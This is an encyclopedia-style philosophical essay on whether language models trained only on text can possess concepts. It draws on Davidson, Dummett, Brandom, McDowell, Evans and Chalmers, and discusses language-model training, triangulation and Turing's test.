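# Do systems that process only language have concepts?

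## Concepts, concept possession and systems trained only on text

A concept is a reusable element of thought that stands for a thing, a kind or a property. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either again in another thought. By convention, concepts are written in capitals and words in quotation marks, so BIRD is the concept and "bird" is the English word. People use concepts to sort things into categories, draw inferences, remember and make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) treats them as the building blocks of thought.

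The question of which creatures have concepts used to be mostly about animals. A dog or a crow perceives its surroundings and acts on what it perceives, but it has no language. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, Michael Dummett and Robert Brandom, have held that nothing without a language can have concepts. Others reply that an animal can have a concept if it can tell the concept's instances from other things and can be right or wrong in doing so. Text-only language models present the opposite case, because they have language but, on most understandings of perception, do not perceive anything. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and in a text-only system the training data, inputs and outputs are all text. Such a system can discuss birds at length in good English, but birds have affected it only through written text.

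Some philosophers hold that having concepts requires having a language. They did not have systems trained only on text in mind, and their claim does not settle whether these systems have concepts. Such a system could meet the language requirement and still fail others. It is also an open question whether its use of words amounts to having a language in these philosophers' sense.

### What it means to have a concept

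Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, and each answer gives "having" one a different meaning.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, which are physical items inside a thinker that carry content and cause other such items to occur. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. Together, these beliefs can cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, they do so because of their parts (DAVE, CATHY, BEN and TALLER) and how those parts are combined. To have a concept is to have a representation of the right type available for thinking. One of Daniel Dennett's objections to this view used the example of a chess computer. It may play as though it thinks moving its queen early is a good idea, although nothing in its program represents that rule. A description of what a system thinks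 may therefore not match anything stored inside it.

Dummett and others hold instead that concepts are abilities. Having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Dummett argued that inner representations only postpone the explanation, because if an image comes to mind when someone thinks of cats, we still have to explain what makes the image stand for cats. Critics answer that the abilities themselves need explaining, and that the abilities view does little to explain how a thinker can form an unlimited number of new thoughts. A text-only system is an awkward case for the abilities view because it can draw inferences about cats in text but can tell cats from non-cats only when they are described.

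A third group identifies concepts with abstract objects, usually with what the logician Gottlob Frege called senses. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet someone can be surprised to learn that Orwell is Blair but not that Orwell is Orwell. The names differ in sense, meaning the way they present him. Christopher Peacocke holds that two concepts are distinct if substituting one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. On this view, having a concept means grasping a sense, which Peacocke explains as meeting the concept's "possession condition". He prefers this to the representation view partly because there may be concepts that no human will ever acquire, and those cannot be representations in anybody's head. Defenders of representations reply that an unacquired concept is a type of representation that has no instances yet, much like a word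 that nobody has spoken.

The question about text-only systems can therefore be whether the network contains representations of a certain kind, whether it has the relevant abilities, or whether it meets the possession conditions. The answers could differ for the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the dispute is about more than the word "concept", since each view brings with it a wider commitment about how to study minds. In research on language models, someone who thinks of concepts as abilities will mostly test what a model does, while someone who thinks of them as representations will also want to look inside it. Some philosophers combine the views, for instance by taking concepts to be representations and sorting them by the senses they express.

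### Reference, conception and understanding

"Concept" is also used more loosely for everything a person knows or believes about a kind of thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the word for the representation and, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, uses "conception" for the body of information that goes with it. Reference, the relation between a concept and the thing in the world it stands for, belongs to the concept. A conception can be badly wrong without changing what the concept refers to. For example, a person who believes that arthritis, a disease of the joints, occurs in muscles has a false belief that is still about arthritis.

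Having a rich conception of water is different from referring to water, and this difference matters more for text-only systems than for almost any other case. A good language model can produce more correct information about water than most people could, so it has something very like a rich conception of water. It may still have no internal state that refers to water, and adding more information would not obviously give it one. Many philosophers think that reference depends in large part on facts outside the thinker. In a well-known example of Hilary Putnam's, two thinkers are alike in every internal respect but refer to different substances, because the rivers where one lives contain H2O and the rivers where the other lives contain a different liquid, XYZ. How a thinker categorizes things does not settle reference either. Someone who looks at a glass of gin and thinks "that is water" is mistaken,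 which is possible only because the thought was already about water.

Having a concept is also different from understanding a word. People seem to have concepts they know no word for, and they use words they only half understand. The meaning of "understanding" is disputed too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it behaves well enough and succeeds on tests, with model-based accounts, which also require satisfactory internal representations of the world. A machine can therefore count as understanding on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one. The paper reports a definition from Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer that requires causal knowledge about concepts and the relations among them. By that definition, a system could have concepts and still not understand much.

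Intentionality, the property of being about something, is broader still. A road sign is about a town, but the sign has no concepts. A frog has a neural state that flies normally cause and that guides the frog's tongue. Many philosophers would allow that this state is about flies, but it does not follow that the frog has the concept FLY. Similarly, English speakers hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, so something in them sorts sounds into those categories, but a person can hear the difference without having any representation of /r/ to use in deliberate thought.

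### The generality constraint

According to the most influential account, having concepts requires being able to recombine them. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed this requirement, the generality constraint, in 1982. Under this constraint, a thinker who can think that one thing, *a*, has the property *F* and that another, *b*, has the property *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*.

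| | is red | is wet |
|---|---|---|
| **The barn** | The barn is red. | The barn is wet. |
| **The towel** | The towel is red. | The towel is wet. |

If someone's thoughts that the barn is red and that the towel is wet contain the concepts BARN, TOWEL, RED and WET, that person must also be able to think the other two thoughts in the table, that the barn is wet and that the towel is red. This holds even if those thoughts are false and the person has never had reason to consider them. The constraint is usually limited to properties that suit the thing, so nobody has to be able to think that seventeen is wet. The frog's state doesn't meet the constraint, because it sets off a strike at a fly but no part of it can be used to think that the fly is dead or that the stone is edible.

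Systematicity is the corresponding pattern in what thinkers and speakers can do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Language models easily produce such pairs and could fill in the table above. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of four stored sentences would also produce all four without containing any reusable parts. Training corpora are so large that it is hard to know whether a model built a sentence from its parts or was trained on something similar. Researchers who study the question therefore often train models on small artificial languages, where they control exactly which combinations appear.

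### How a language model is trained

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, or weight, on each connection between them. To train one on text, engineers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises that list layer by layer, using a mechanism, attention, that draws in information from the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the numbers for "it" take up information from "class". At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

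P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. After "To be or not to", the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave "be" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. An optimization algorithm then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. These steps are repeated over an enormous amount of text. For its V4 series, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and a larger one on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), using web pages, mathematics, program code, scientific papers and other long documents.

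The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers to prompts, then adjust it using people's rankings of its responses, so that it tends to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Methods vary between developers. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, the model itself did much of the scoring against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations.

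Scores of this kind make it less clear that a system learns only from text. A score based on whether a program works carries a little information about something other than what people tend to write, though receiving it is nothing like seeing or touching.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a system trained to predict words does nothing else, and so cannot reason or have concepts. They find two mistakes in it. People who argue this way overlook the later training, which optimizes a chatbot for things other than likely continuations. Even for a base model, they confuse the objective that shaped the system with a full description of what it does. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced eyes and immune systems, whose workings nobody could infer from the word "reproduction". Similarly, a network may need to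 do a good deal of internal work to predict well. The larger V4 base model, before any chatbot training, scored 90.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with five worked examples to show it the format.

The score is limited evidence, since the exam questions and their answers may have been in the training data. Exposing the fallacy also doesn't show that language models have concepts. The training data and objective do limit what a network can learn, and arguments from those limits are legitimate. But they have to show that a system with that training cannot acquire what a particular account of concepts requires, and calling the system's task "prediction" does not show this.

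### Which systems have only text

By late 2026 most of the best-known language models no longer processed only language. Anthropic's *Models overview* listed four current Claude models in October, all of which accept images as well as text. So do all the recent models in OpenAI's *Models*, a catalogue from the summer, and the newer flagship described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for a July release, lists audio and video as inputs in addition to text and images. All of these models answer in text.

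DeepSeek V4 is the important exception. DeepSeek (2026) lists text as the model's only modality, and NVIDIA lists text as the modality of the training data for a version from August. On reasoning tests, its developers put it about three to six months behind the strongest closed models of the time. But the company was already working on other kinds of input, and the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, takes images and was trained on image data from the start. Strictly, then, the question covers DeepSeek V4, most language models from before about 2023, and the small models that researchers train on text for experiments.

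How much difference images make depends on what perception is. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers separates three strands in the ordinary notion of sensing: input from the outside world; sensory experience, such as the way red looks; and analog or iconic representation, which shares some of the structure of what it represents, as a picture does. Normal vision has all three, but any one of them can be absent. Mental imagery needs no input, unconscious perception comes without experience, and a digital sensor may use no analog representation.

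Text gives a language model input from the world, but not analog representation or experience. The words arrive as discrete tokens whose form doesn't resemble what they describe, and receiving tokens doesn't in itself bring experience. (Whether a language model could have experience for some other reason is a separate question.) For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers counts any one of the three as sensing, and by that broad definition a text-only system does sense. The claim that these systems "perceive nothing" is therefore false if perceiving requires only input from the world, but true if it requires analog representation or experience.

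Images add less to this than one might expect. Chalmers points out that image files are normally digital too, and that it is far from obvious that a model which processes them has sensory experience. Image processing may still come closer to analog representation than he allows. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a vision component turns each picture into a spatial grid of features before these join the text. Unlike a verbal description, the grid keeps some of the picture's layout. Test results have shown little sign of a large gap between models with and without images. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, came in a text-only version and one that took images, and Chalmers reports that they did about equally well on law exams and other standardized tests. Those tests are in words, however, so pictures would be expected to help least there.

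### Three test concepts

An account of concepts may work for one kind of concept but not another, so it helps to test each account on the same few examples. RED, WATER and PRIME NUMBER are useful examples because they differ in what a thinker might need, besides words, to possess them.

RED is the natural example for anyone who thinks that concepts depend on the senses. Text can convey that blood is red, that red is next to orange, and that red light has a longer wavelength than blue, but it can't convey how red looks. If having the concept RED requires knowing how red looks, no amount of text is enough. Chalmers thinks that a thinker without senses could learn the word "red" and use it knowledgeably, but would only partly understand the concept.

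Having the concept WATER depends less on knowing how water looks and tastes than on being linked to a particular substance. People had the concept long before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen, and Putnam's story of H2O and XYZ suggests that no description in a thinker's head is enough to settle which liquid the thinker means. The thinker also needs a suitable connection to the substance itself. This connection need not come from seeing or touching water, and a language community may be able to provide it.

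The concept PRIME NUMBER seems to require no sensory experience. A prime is a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself, and anyone can check whether 91 is prime by division alone (it is not, since 7 times 13 is 91). If text-only systems have any concepts, this ought to be among the easiest to establish. However, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that human concepts, even mathematical ones, have a sensory basis. Their view has not found wide acceptance, and Barsalou himself allows that an artificial system might have concepts without such a basis.

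## Arguments that only language users have concepts

Philosophers have mostly assumed that speech depends on thought. Someone who sincerely says that a candle has gone out believes that it has, and means to say something true. The reverse claim, that a creature without speech has no thoughts and therefore no concepts, is controversial. Donald Davidson remarked that other philosophers took sides on it more often than they argued for it. He argued for it in "Thought and Talk" (1975), later published in Portuguese as *Pensamento e Fala* (Davidson, 2013), and again in "Rational Animals" (1982), which he reprinted with later essays on the same theme in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001).

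Davidson held that a creature has no thoughts unless it can interpret the speech of another. By "thoughts" he meant propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires, hopes, intentions and other states whose content a sentence can give, as in "she hopes that the train is late". He did not think that thinking is silent speech or that every thought needs a sentence to express it, and he allowed that people have thoughts they can't find words for. Understanding others matters more to his argument than talking does, and two people who understand each other need not speak the same language.

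### Belief and the possibility of error

Combining the two essays gives the following argument:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is so, and that takes the concept of belief.
3. A creature can get the concept of belief only by interpreting what others say.
4. So a creature that does not interpret speech has no beliefs.
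5. Desires, intentions and the other attitudes all depend on beliefs, so it has none of those either.
6. Having a concept requires having beliefs that involve it, so it has no concepts.

The first five steps mention only the concept of belief. The sixth introduces ordinary concepts such as CAT. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but Davidson denies that such an ability amounts to having the concept. He holds that a thinker has CAT only if it can make sense of mistakenly judging something to be a cat. It also needs many beliefs about what cats are, for instance that they are animals and can move about freely, although there is no fixed list. Similarly, a thirsty dog that goes to its bowl and ignores a tray of sand can tell water from sand, but by Davidson's standard it lacks the concept WATER unless it can make sense of having mistaken some other liquid for water.

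### The dog and the apple

Before giving his argument, Davidson tries to make people less confident that animals have beliefs. He discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't notice and barks up into the oak. Malcolm thought onlookers would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, and asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. "Thought and Talk" has a similar example, in which a dog knows that its master is home. The master, Mr Smith, is president of the bank, and Davidson sees no way to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

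A person can believe something of George Orwell without believing it of Eric Blair, even though they are the same man. If no such difference exists for a dog, Davidson doubts that we are reporting a belief at all when we say what the dog "believes".

To avoid this problem, we could say only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answers that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, and that no description seems to suit. Even thinking of it as a tree, he argues, would require general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, and burn. This answer assumes that the dog's way of picking out the tree must match a description people use. The dog might instead combine smell, shape and the chance of finding a cat in a way that no English word captures. Behaviour also gives some evidence about how a dog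 thinks of its master. If it greets him just as warmly after he has left his job as a bank's president, it is probably not thinking of him as the bank's president.

In Davidson's second case, someone offers a man an apple and a pear, and he takes the apple. He may prefer apples, but he may also prefer whatever is on his left, whatever is red rather than yellow, or whatever he saw first. Davidson accepts that repeating the test makes some of these readings more plausible than others. But to repeat it, the experimenter has to know what the man would count as the same choice, which depends on how the man thinks of the options. Psychologists normally rely on language to find this out.

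Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson more than 20 years before, replied in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985) that this is a standard problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks that a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. In the fruit example, an experimenter can switch the sides, use green apples and red pears, and show the pear first. Suppes pointed to a large literature on which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer. If Davidson's argument were taken literally, no definite conclusion could be drawn from that work. Suppes also doubted that asking people is as useful as Davidson supposed, because they often can't explain even their important decisions.

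Davidson grants that spoken evidence also leaves interpretation open. Everything a speaker has said so far fits endless possible languages, which differ about sentences the speaker has not yet uttered. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he adds that several interpretations would remain even if the speaker could utter every sentence of a language. He finds this no more worrying than having several scales for measuring temperature. For sentences not yet spoken, he relies on induction, since we can trust an interpretation more the longer it keeps working. An observer of dogs can use induction too. Speech does allow much finer distinctions, such as between the thought that all cats scratch and the thought that these three cats do. The lack of speech therefore limits what an observer can find out about a dog, but it does not show that the dog has no beliefs.

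In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Roskies asks why speech should count for so much more than other behaviour, given that Davidson would credit a silent person with beliefs. Davidson could answer that the silent person is able to speak. But then the ability to speak must matter for some reason other than the evidence it provides, and the examples of the dog and the apple don't show what that reason is.

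Davidson himself thought these considerations showed only that there probably can't be much thought without language. Couto (2022) extends this modest reading to all of Davidson's arguments, taking them to show that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. The reading suits the dog and the apple, but it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's unqualified statements that a creature cannot have a thought without language and that dogs do not have beliefs.

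Davidson also argues that successfully predicting what animals will do by attributing beliefs to them does not show that they have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing of engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's movements by its desire to destroy an aeroplane, and might have no better explanation, but the missile has no desires. Davidson admits that animals are far more like people than missiles are, and that we often have no better explanation of what animals do. He therefore needs to identify something that thought requires and only language can provide.

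### What the concept of belief involves

Davidson argues that surprise requires the concept of belief. His example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson distinguishes being surprised from being startled, which requires no beliefs. To be surprised, the man has to be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He has to think that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

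The same episode can be described more simply. The man first believes that the coin is there, then believes that it is not, and the change makes him stop and search. These thoughts are all about coins and pockets, not beliefs. Davidson, who holds that a creature must have many beliefs to have any, replies that no creature could have that many without sometimes being surprised in the fuller sense. He says little to support this reply. A defender could add that, without some grasp of error, nothing separates a false belief from a response that has merely misfired, as when a thermostat next to a hot lamp switches off the heating in a cold room. This is a serious point, but it may show only that a believer must be able to correct itself, not that it must have thoughts about its own beliefs.

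The requirement also makes it hard to see how anyone acquires beliefs. If a child has no beliefs until it has the concept of belief, and cannot have that concept without beliefs, it must acquire both together. Davidson accepts this and says that people lack a good vocabulary for the stages between having neither and having both. Suppes found it implausible because a child learning to crawl already seems to have beliefs about what it can and cannot do. Even at about 22 months, when children speak in single words, it is hard to credit them with a general concept of belief or truth.

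The third step, from the concept of belief to language, rests on an account of how people interpret one another. Suppose an interpreter is trying to work out what Smith's sentences mean, and observes that Smith accepts "It is raining" as true when it is raining nearby. From many such observations, the interpreter works out the conditions under which each of Smith's sentences is true. Sometimes, though, Smith accepts "It is raining" when the weather is dry, and the interpreter has to treat this as a mistake. According to Davidson, the idea of belief accounts for the difference between what is true and what a speaker holds to be true, and people understand the idea only in that role.

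Interpreters need the idea of error, but other creatures may need it too. A solitary creature that returns to a food store and finds it empty might have a use for the idea that it had been wrong. In "Rational Animals", Davidson concedes that he doesn't know how to show that language is the only way to grasp the contrast between belief and truth. He instead offers an analogy with triangulation, in which two creatures locate an object by responding both to it and to each other.

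Davidson needs the missing argument to answer an example he borrows from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet, who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. He puts a piece of shiny metal in his fire and finds that he still can't hammer it out. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description takes Arthur's reasoning for granted. But he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has thoughts about his own thoughts. To keep the third step, Davidson must therefore deny that Arthur is surprised, however Arthur behaves, and it is hard to justify this denial without already assuming that thought requires language.

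Roskies makes a more general objection, that the argument uses "concept of belief" in different senses. In a demanding sense, a creature has the concept only if it can credit others with representations of the world that may be false. Young children talk about what they want and think before they reliably show this ability, so belief does not seem to require it. In a weaker sense, having the concept means only appreciating that things may not be as one takes them to be. Belief may well require that much, but it is far from clear that this requires language, and Roskies cites research on infants and animals to argue that it does not. Roskies thinks the argument also fails if the concept is understood in an intermediate sense, as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion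 does not follow.

Davidson could reply that he always means the concept of objective truth. That would remove the ambiguity, but he would still have to show that only speakers can have that concept, which he said he could not do. He makes a good case that having beliefs involves some sensitivity to error, but a much weaker case that only language can provide that sensitivity.

### Explaining concepts without inner symbols

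Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, started instead from the question of how to explain anyone's grasp of a concept. He took concepts to be abilities, as described above, and thought that explaining them meant explaining what people can do when they have mastered a language. His main opponents were philosophers who explain mastery of a language by appeal to symbols in the mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Dummett's argument as a warning against treating a first language like a second one. An English speaker who is learning French may understand "chat" by translating it as "cat". Dummett concluded that we can't explain her understanding of "cat" in the same way, as translation into an inner symbol for cats, because her grasp of that symbol would also need explaining. If a further symbol explains it, her grasp of that symbol needs explaining too, and so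 on without end. If the explanation can stop at a symbol that she simply knows how to use, it could have stopped at the English word.

Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of a language of thought, had replied to this kind of argument in 1975 with a comparison to computers. A compiler translates a program into machine code before the computer runs it. Nothing then has to translate or understand the machine code, because the hardware is built so that each instruction has the right effect. Inner symbols might likewise have the right effects on other symbols and on behaviour without the thinker having to interpret them.

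This stops the regress, but the comparison with hardware doesn't explain what makes an inner symbol stand for cats and not for something else. Defenders of inner symbols have offered several explanations, including that a symbol stands for cats because cats normally cause it. Those explanations may fail, but Dummett likewise has to explain how the sound "cat" comes to stand for cats.

Even if there are no inner symbols, it doesn't follow without a further premise that concepts require language, because many abilities do not depend on language. Pigeons can learn to peck at red discs and leave green ones alone, so if having the concept RED is partly an ability to tell red things from others, pigeons have that part. Dummett's view is more plausible for PRIME NUMBER, since it is hard to imagine how a creature could test whether 91 is prime without numerals or some other notation.

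Dummett granted that animals have what he called proto-thoughts. These guide what an animal is doing at the moment, but the animal cannot consider them apart from its situation, as people can with words. This plausibly describes one difference between dogs and people. It supports a language requirement for concepts only if having a concept includes being able to consider a thought apart from one's situation, and only language makes that possible.

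### Responding to red and having the concept RED

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that responding reliably to something is not enough for having a concept of it. A parrot might learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and its responses might always match those of a person with good eyesight. A thermometer fitted with a loudspeaker could announce "It's warm" just as reliably. If reliable response were enough, the parrot and the thermometer would both have concepts, and so would a lump of iron, which responds to damp air by rusting.

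According to Brandom, a parrot that squawks "red" does not understand what follows from its remark or what would support it. A person who calls a curtain red can infer that it is coloured and that it is not green. Learning that the curtain is scarlet gives her a reason to call it red, and if somebody disagrees, she can defend what she said or withdraw it. Brandom took his view from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who argued that nobody can have one colour concept without having many other concepts.

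Brandom's wider view is a form of inferentialism, which holds that a word or concept gets its content from the inferences it licenses. He thinks these inferences belong to a social practice in which speakers keep track of what each of them has committed to defending and is entitled to say. So on his account, having concepts requires taking part in a linguistic practice.

The parrot is a convincing example of reliable response without a concept. It is weaker evidence that concepts require language, because the parrot makes one response to one feature and does nothing further with it. Malcolm's dog would be a harder case if it searched the oak without success and then went straight to the maple, as if it had reasoned that the cat must be in one tree or the other. If this is inference, states that represent trees and cats can have a role in inference without speech. Brandom would deny that it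 is inference, because he holds that inferring involves being subject to standards of correctness, which exist only where members of a community hold one another to them. This social claim needs its own support, since someone can reject it and still agree that the parrot lacks a concept.

Inferentialists also face the question of how much inference is enough for having a concept. People who agree that blood is red may disagree about whether something that is a certain shade of orange can also be red, or about what makes an object red. If every inference they draw contributes to the concept, they will seldom have exactly the same concept. If only some inferences matter, an inferentialist has to say which ones. The problem is less pressing for PRIME NUMBER, because its definition settles many of the relevant inferences.

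John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), also ties concepts to reasons and thinks that people acquire concepts by learning a language as they grow up. He differs from Brandom over perception. For Brandom, a person who sees something red responds to it reliably, as the parrot does, but the person's response has content because it has a place in a practice of reasoning. McDowell objects to accounts in which experience only causes beliefs. When someone sees that a curtain is red, the experience itself gives her a reason to believe it, and he argues that it can do so only if the experience already involves concepts.

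McDowell accepts that animals perceive and respond intelligently to their environment, but denies that they have this conceptual kind of experience. A critic may reply that a person and a cat watching the same bird seem to have much in common, and that language might change how people use what they perceive without changing every aspect of perception. McDowell's requirements are also harder for a text-only system to meet, because he holds that the content of concepts such as RED depends on experience as well as language.

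### Why fluent language is not enough

Each of these arguments, if it succeeds, shows that language is necessary for having concepts, not that it is sufficient. For example, a machine that has a language might still lack the experience that McDowell requires.

Davidson comes closest to offering a sufficient condition as well, and Roskies suggests that he regarded language as both necessary and sufficient for thought. In "Rational Animals" Davidson says that linguistic communication is clearly enough to show command of the contrast between what someone believes and what is so. Communication, in his sense, requires each participant to have the concept of a shared world and to think correctly that the other has it too, so producing appropriate sentences is not enough. Anything that communicates in this sense has concepts by definition. To apply his claim to a machine, one would first have to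 show that the machine communicates in this sense, and its fluency alone does not show that. In 1982 Davidson expressly left open whether computers' origin is all that prevents them from being rational.

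## What the language-based accounts ask of a system that has only text

In 1990 Davidson returned to the question of whether a computer could think, which he had left open in 1982. He still saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not have beliefs and desires. But he argued that if a machine interacts with the world only by exchanging text, we have no reason to suppose that it means anything by its words. His argument depends on triangulation, which he had introduced as an analogy in "Rational Animals" and later made central to his account of thought.

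### Triangulation

Davidson used "triangulation" for a relation between two speakers and a world they share. In a passage that opens James's *Triangulating Triangulation*, he says that thought can be objective only if at least two creatures react at the same time to the same "distal stimuli" and also to each other. Distal stimuli are things in the surroundings, such as a tree or an animal, as opposed to light entering the eye. One of his later examples involves a lion:

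1. Two creatures see a lion, and each hides behind a tree.
2. Each also sees the other hide, so each can connect the lion with the other's reaction.
3. After this has happened several times, either creature will hide when the other does, even if it has not seen the lion itself.
4. One day the light is poor, and one of them reacts to the lion as it normally reacts to a gazelle. Their reactions to the same animal now differ, and this gives them a possible use for the idea of a mistake.

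Davidson thought this arrangement helps determine what a thought is about. The philosopher Tyler Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. Davidson objected that a belief about a lion has many normal causes, including the lion, the light from it and the firing of the optic nerve. Two observers do not share nerve signals or rays of light, so the nearest cause they have in common is the lion.

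The second creature also provides a standard for error. Davidson describes an octopus that trainers have taught to react differently to the letters V and W. If it reacts to a V the way it was taught to react to a W, the trainers call this a mistake, but they are applying their own idea of which shapes are alike. The octopus's behavior still fits some rule or other. With a partner whose reactions can differ from its own, a creature has something to check its reactions against.

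Davidson thinks triangulation is necessary for having concepts but not sufficient. A creature with the concept LION also needs a network of related concepts, and it has to learn to explain mistakes, for example by saying that something only looked green. Ludwig argues in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation gives minimal help in explaining how thoughts and words get objective content. The fourth step is an obvious one to question, because two animals can react differently without either of them treating the difference as a mistake, and Davidson admits that he does not explain how they come to treat it as one. If Ludwig is right, a system's failure to triangulate is weaker evidence that it lacks concepts than Davidson supposed.

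### Davidson on Turing's test

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplified it by removing the person, so that the interrogator questions a single machine and has to decide whether it is thinking.

Davidson accepts that if the machine answers in faultless English and seems to know a lot about the world, thought must somehow be responsible for its answers. But the thought may have been the programmer's. A programmer who understands English might have given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. Its sentences would then make sense to a reader, although the machine meant nothing by them. More questions will not help the interrogator, because each answer is only more text. Davidson therefore wants the interrogator to be able to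 see the machine and check whether its words vary with events that both can observe.

Even a robot with a camera might fail this revised test. Engineers could program it to produce the sentence "That's a dog" whenever a dog came into range. Davidson compares the robot to a person who learned the word "dog" from creatures he calls cogs, which look exactly like dogs. If she says "That's a dog" when she meets a real dog, she is wrong, because for her the word applies to cogs. Davidson concludes that meaning requires a history of dealing with the right things, so being able to respond correctly now does not settle what a speaker means.

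Unlike the machine Davidson imagined, language models learned the connections between words from text rather than having a programmer write them in. People wrote much of that text because they had encountered the things it describes, such as dogs. Davidson required a thought about squid to trace back causally to squid, and a model's use of "squid" does, through the people who wrote the text it learned from. He even counted exchanging letters as a way of getting to know a person. But in basic cases he plainly had direct contact in mind, and whether a causal chain through other people's words is enough depends on how far reference can be borrowed from other speakers.

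Current models also do much better on another of Davidson's requirements, that a machine must have a great many beliefs to have even one. He described a computer that gives the time of a flight from Turin to London without knowing what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. A good language model can answer questions about all of this and most related matters. Davidson could say that the model merely stores this information, but he would now have to rely almost entirely on its lack of the necessary history.

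*Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen 2018) quotes Davidson's view that the most basic sentences, including "Red", get their content from whatever in the world causes us to hold them true. A text-only model has never accepted "Red" because of something red in front of it, and this gap in its history matters a great deal for the concept RED.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts require causal contact but denies that thinking in general does. He imagines that a sandstorm produces, by chance, a double of a man called John. The double behaves just as John does but cannot think about Plato or water, because nothing has connected it with either. A brain kept alive in a vat, cut off from the world, would have the same limitation, but it could still dream and know what legs are for. It would also be as good at mathematics as a normal person with the same brain,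 so on this view isolation does not rule out the concept PRIME NUMBER.

This is a good objection to the step from "cannot think about water" to "cannot think". It is weaker support for thought in language models, because we imagine the brain as having experiences and human mental abilities, which make it easy to credit with thought. Extending the argument to a language model requires showing that the model's own processing amounts to mathematical thought. Davidson would also object to starting with mathematics. He complained that mathematical examples lack the shared stimulus that could give two people's words the same content.

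### Whether a conversation about text forms a triangle

A chatbot and its user can both respond to the text of their conversation. Suppose the user pastes in a calculation that ends with the claim that 91 is prime. The chatbot points out the mistake, and the user checks the division and corrects the calculation. Both have responded to the same lines and to each other, and either could have been wrong.

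Davidson's rule is to look for the nearest shared cause, which in an exchange between a chatbot and a user is the writing. Such exchanges might therefore help to give a system concepts of words, numerals, sentences and computer programs. But when the conversation turns to the water in a lake, the nearest shared cause is a sentence about the lake, because the chatbot has only the description, even if the user has swum there.

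The reply is therefore strongest for PRIME NUMBER. A numeral is not a number, but most people find out whether a number is prime by working it out in writing, and two parties can go through that working line by line. Even so, Davidson required both creatures to find the same things similar. A reader sees letters while the model receives tokens, and a spelling mistake that the reader barely notices can change the tokens a great deal. A base model also learns from writers who never respond to it. If triangulation has to happen while concepts are forming, conversation after this training may come too late.

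### Interpreting a model as having beliefs

Although Davidson rejected Turing's test, he agreed with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the thinker. Millions of people now read chatbots' answers as ordinary English and seldom have trouble. This suggests that a well-behaved model might have beliefs by Davidson's standard.

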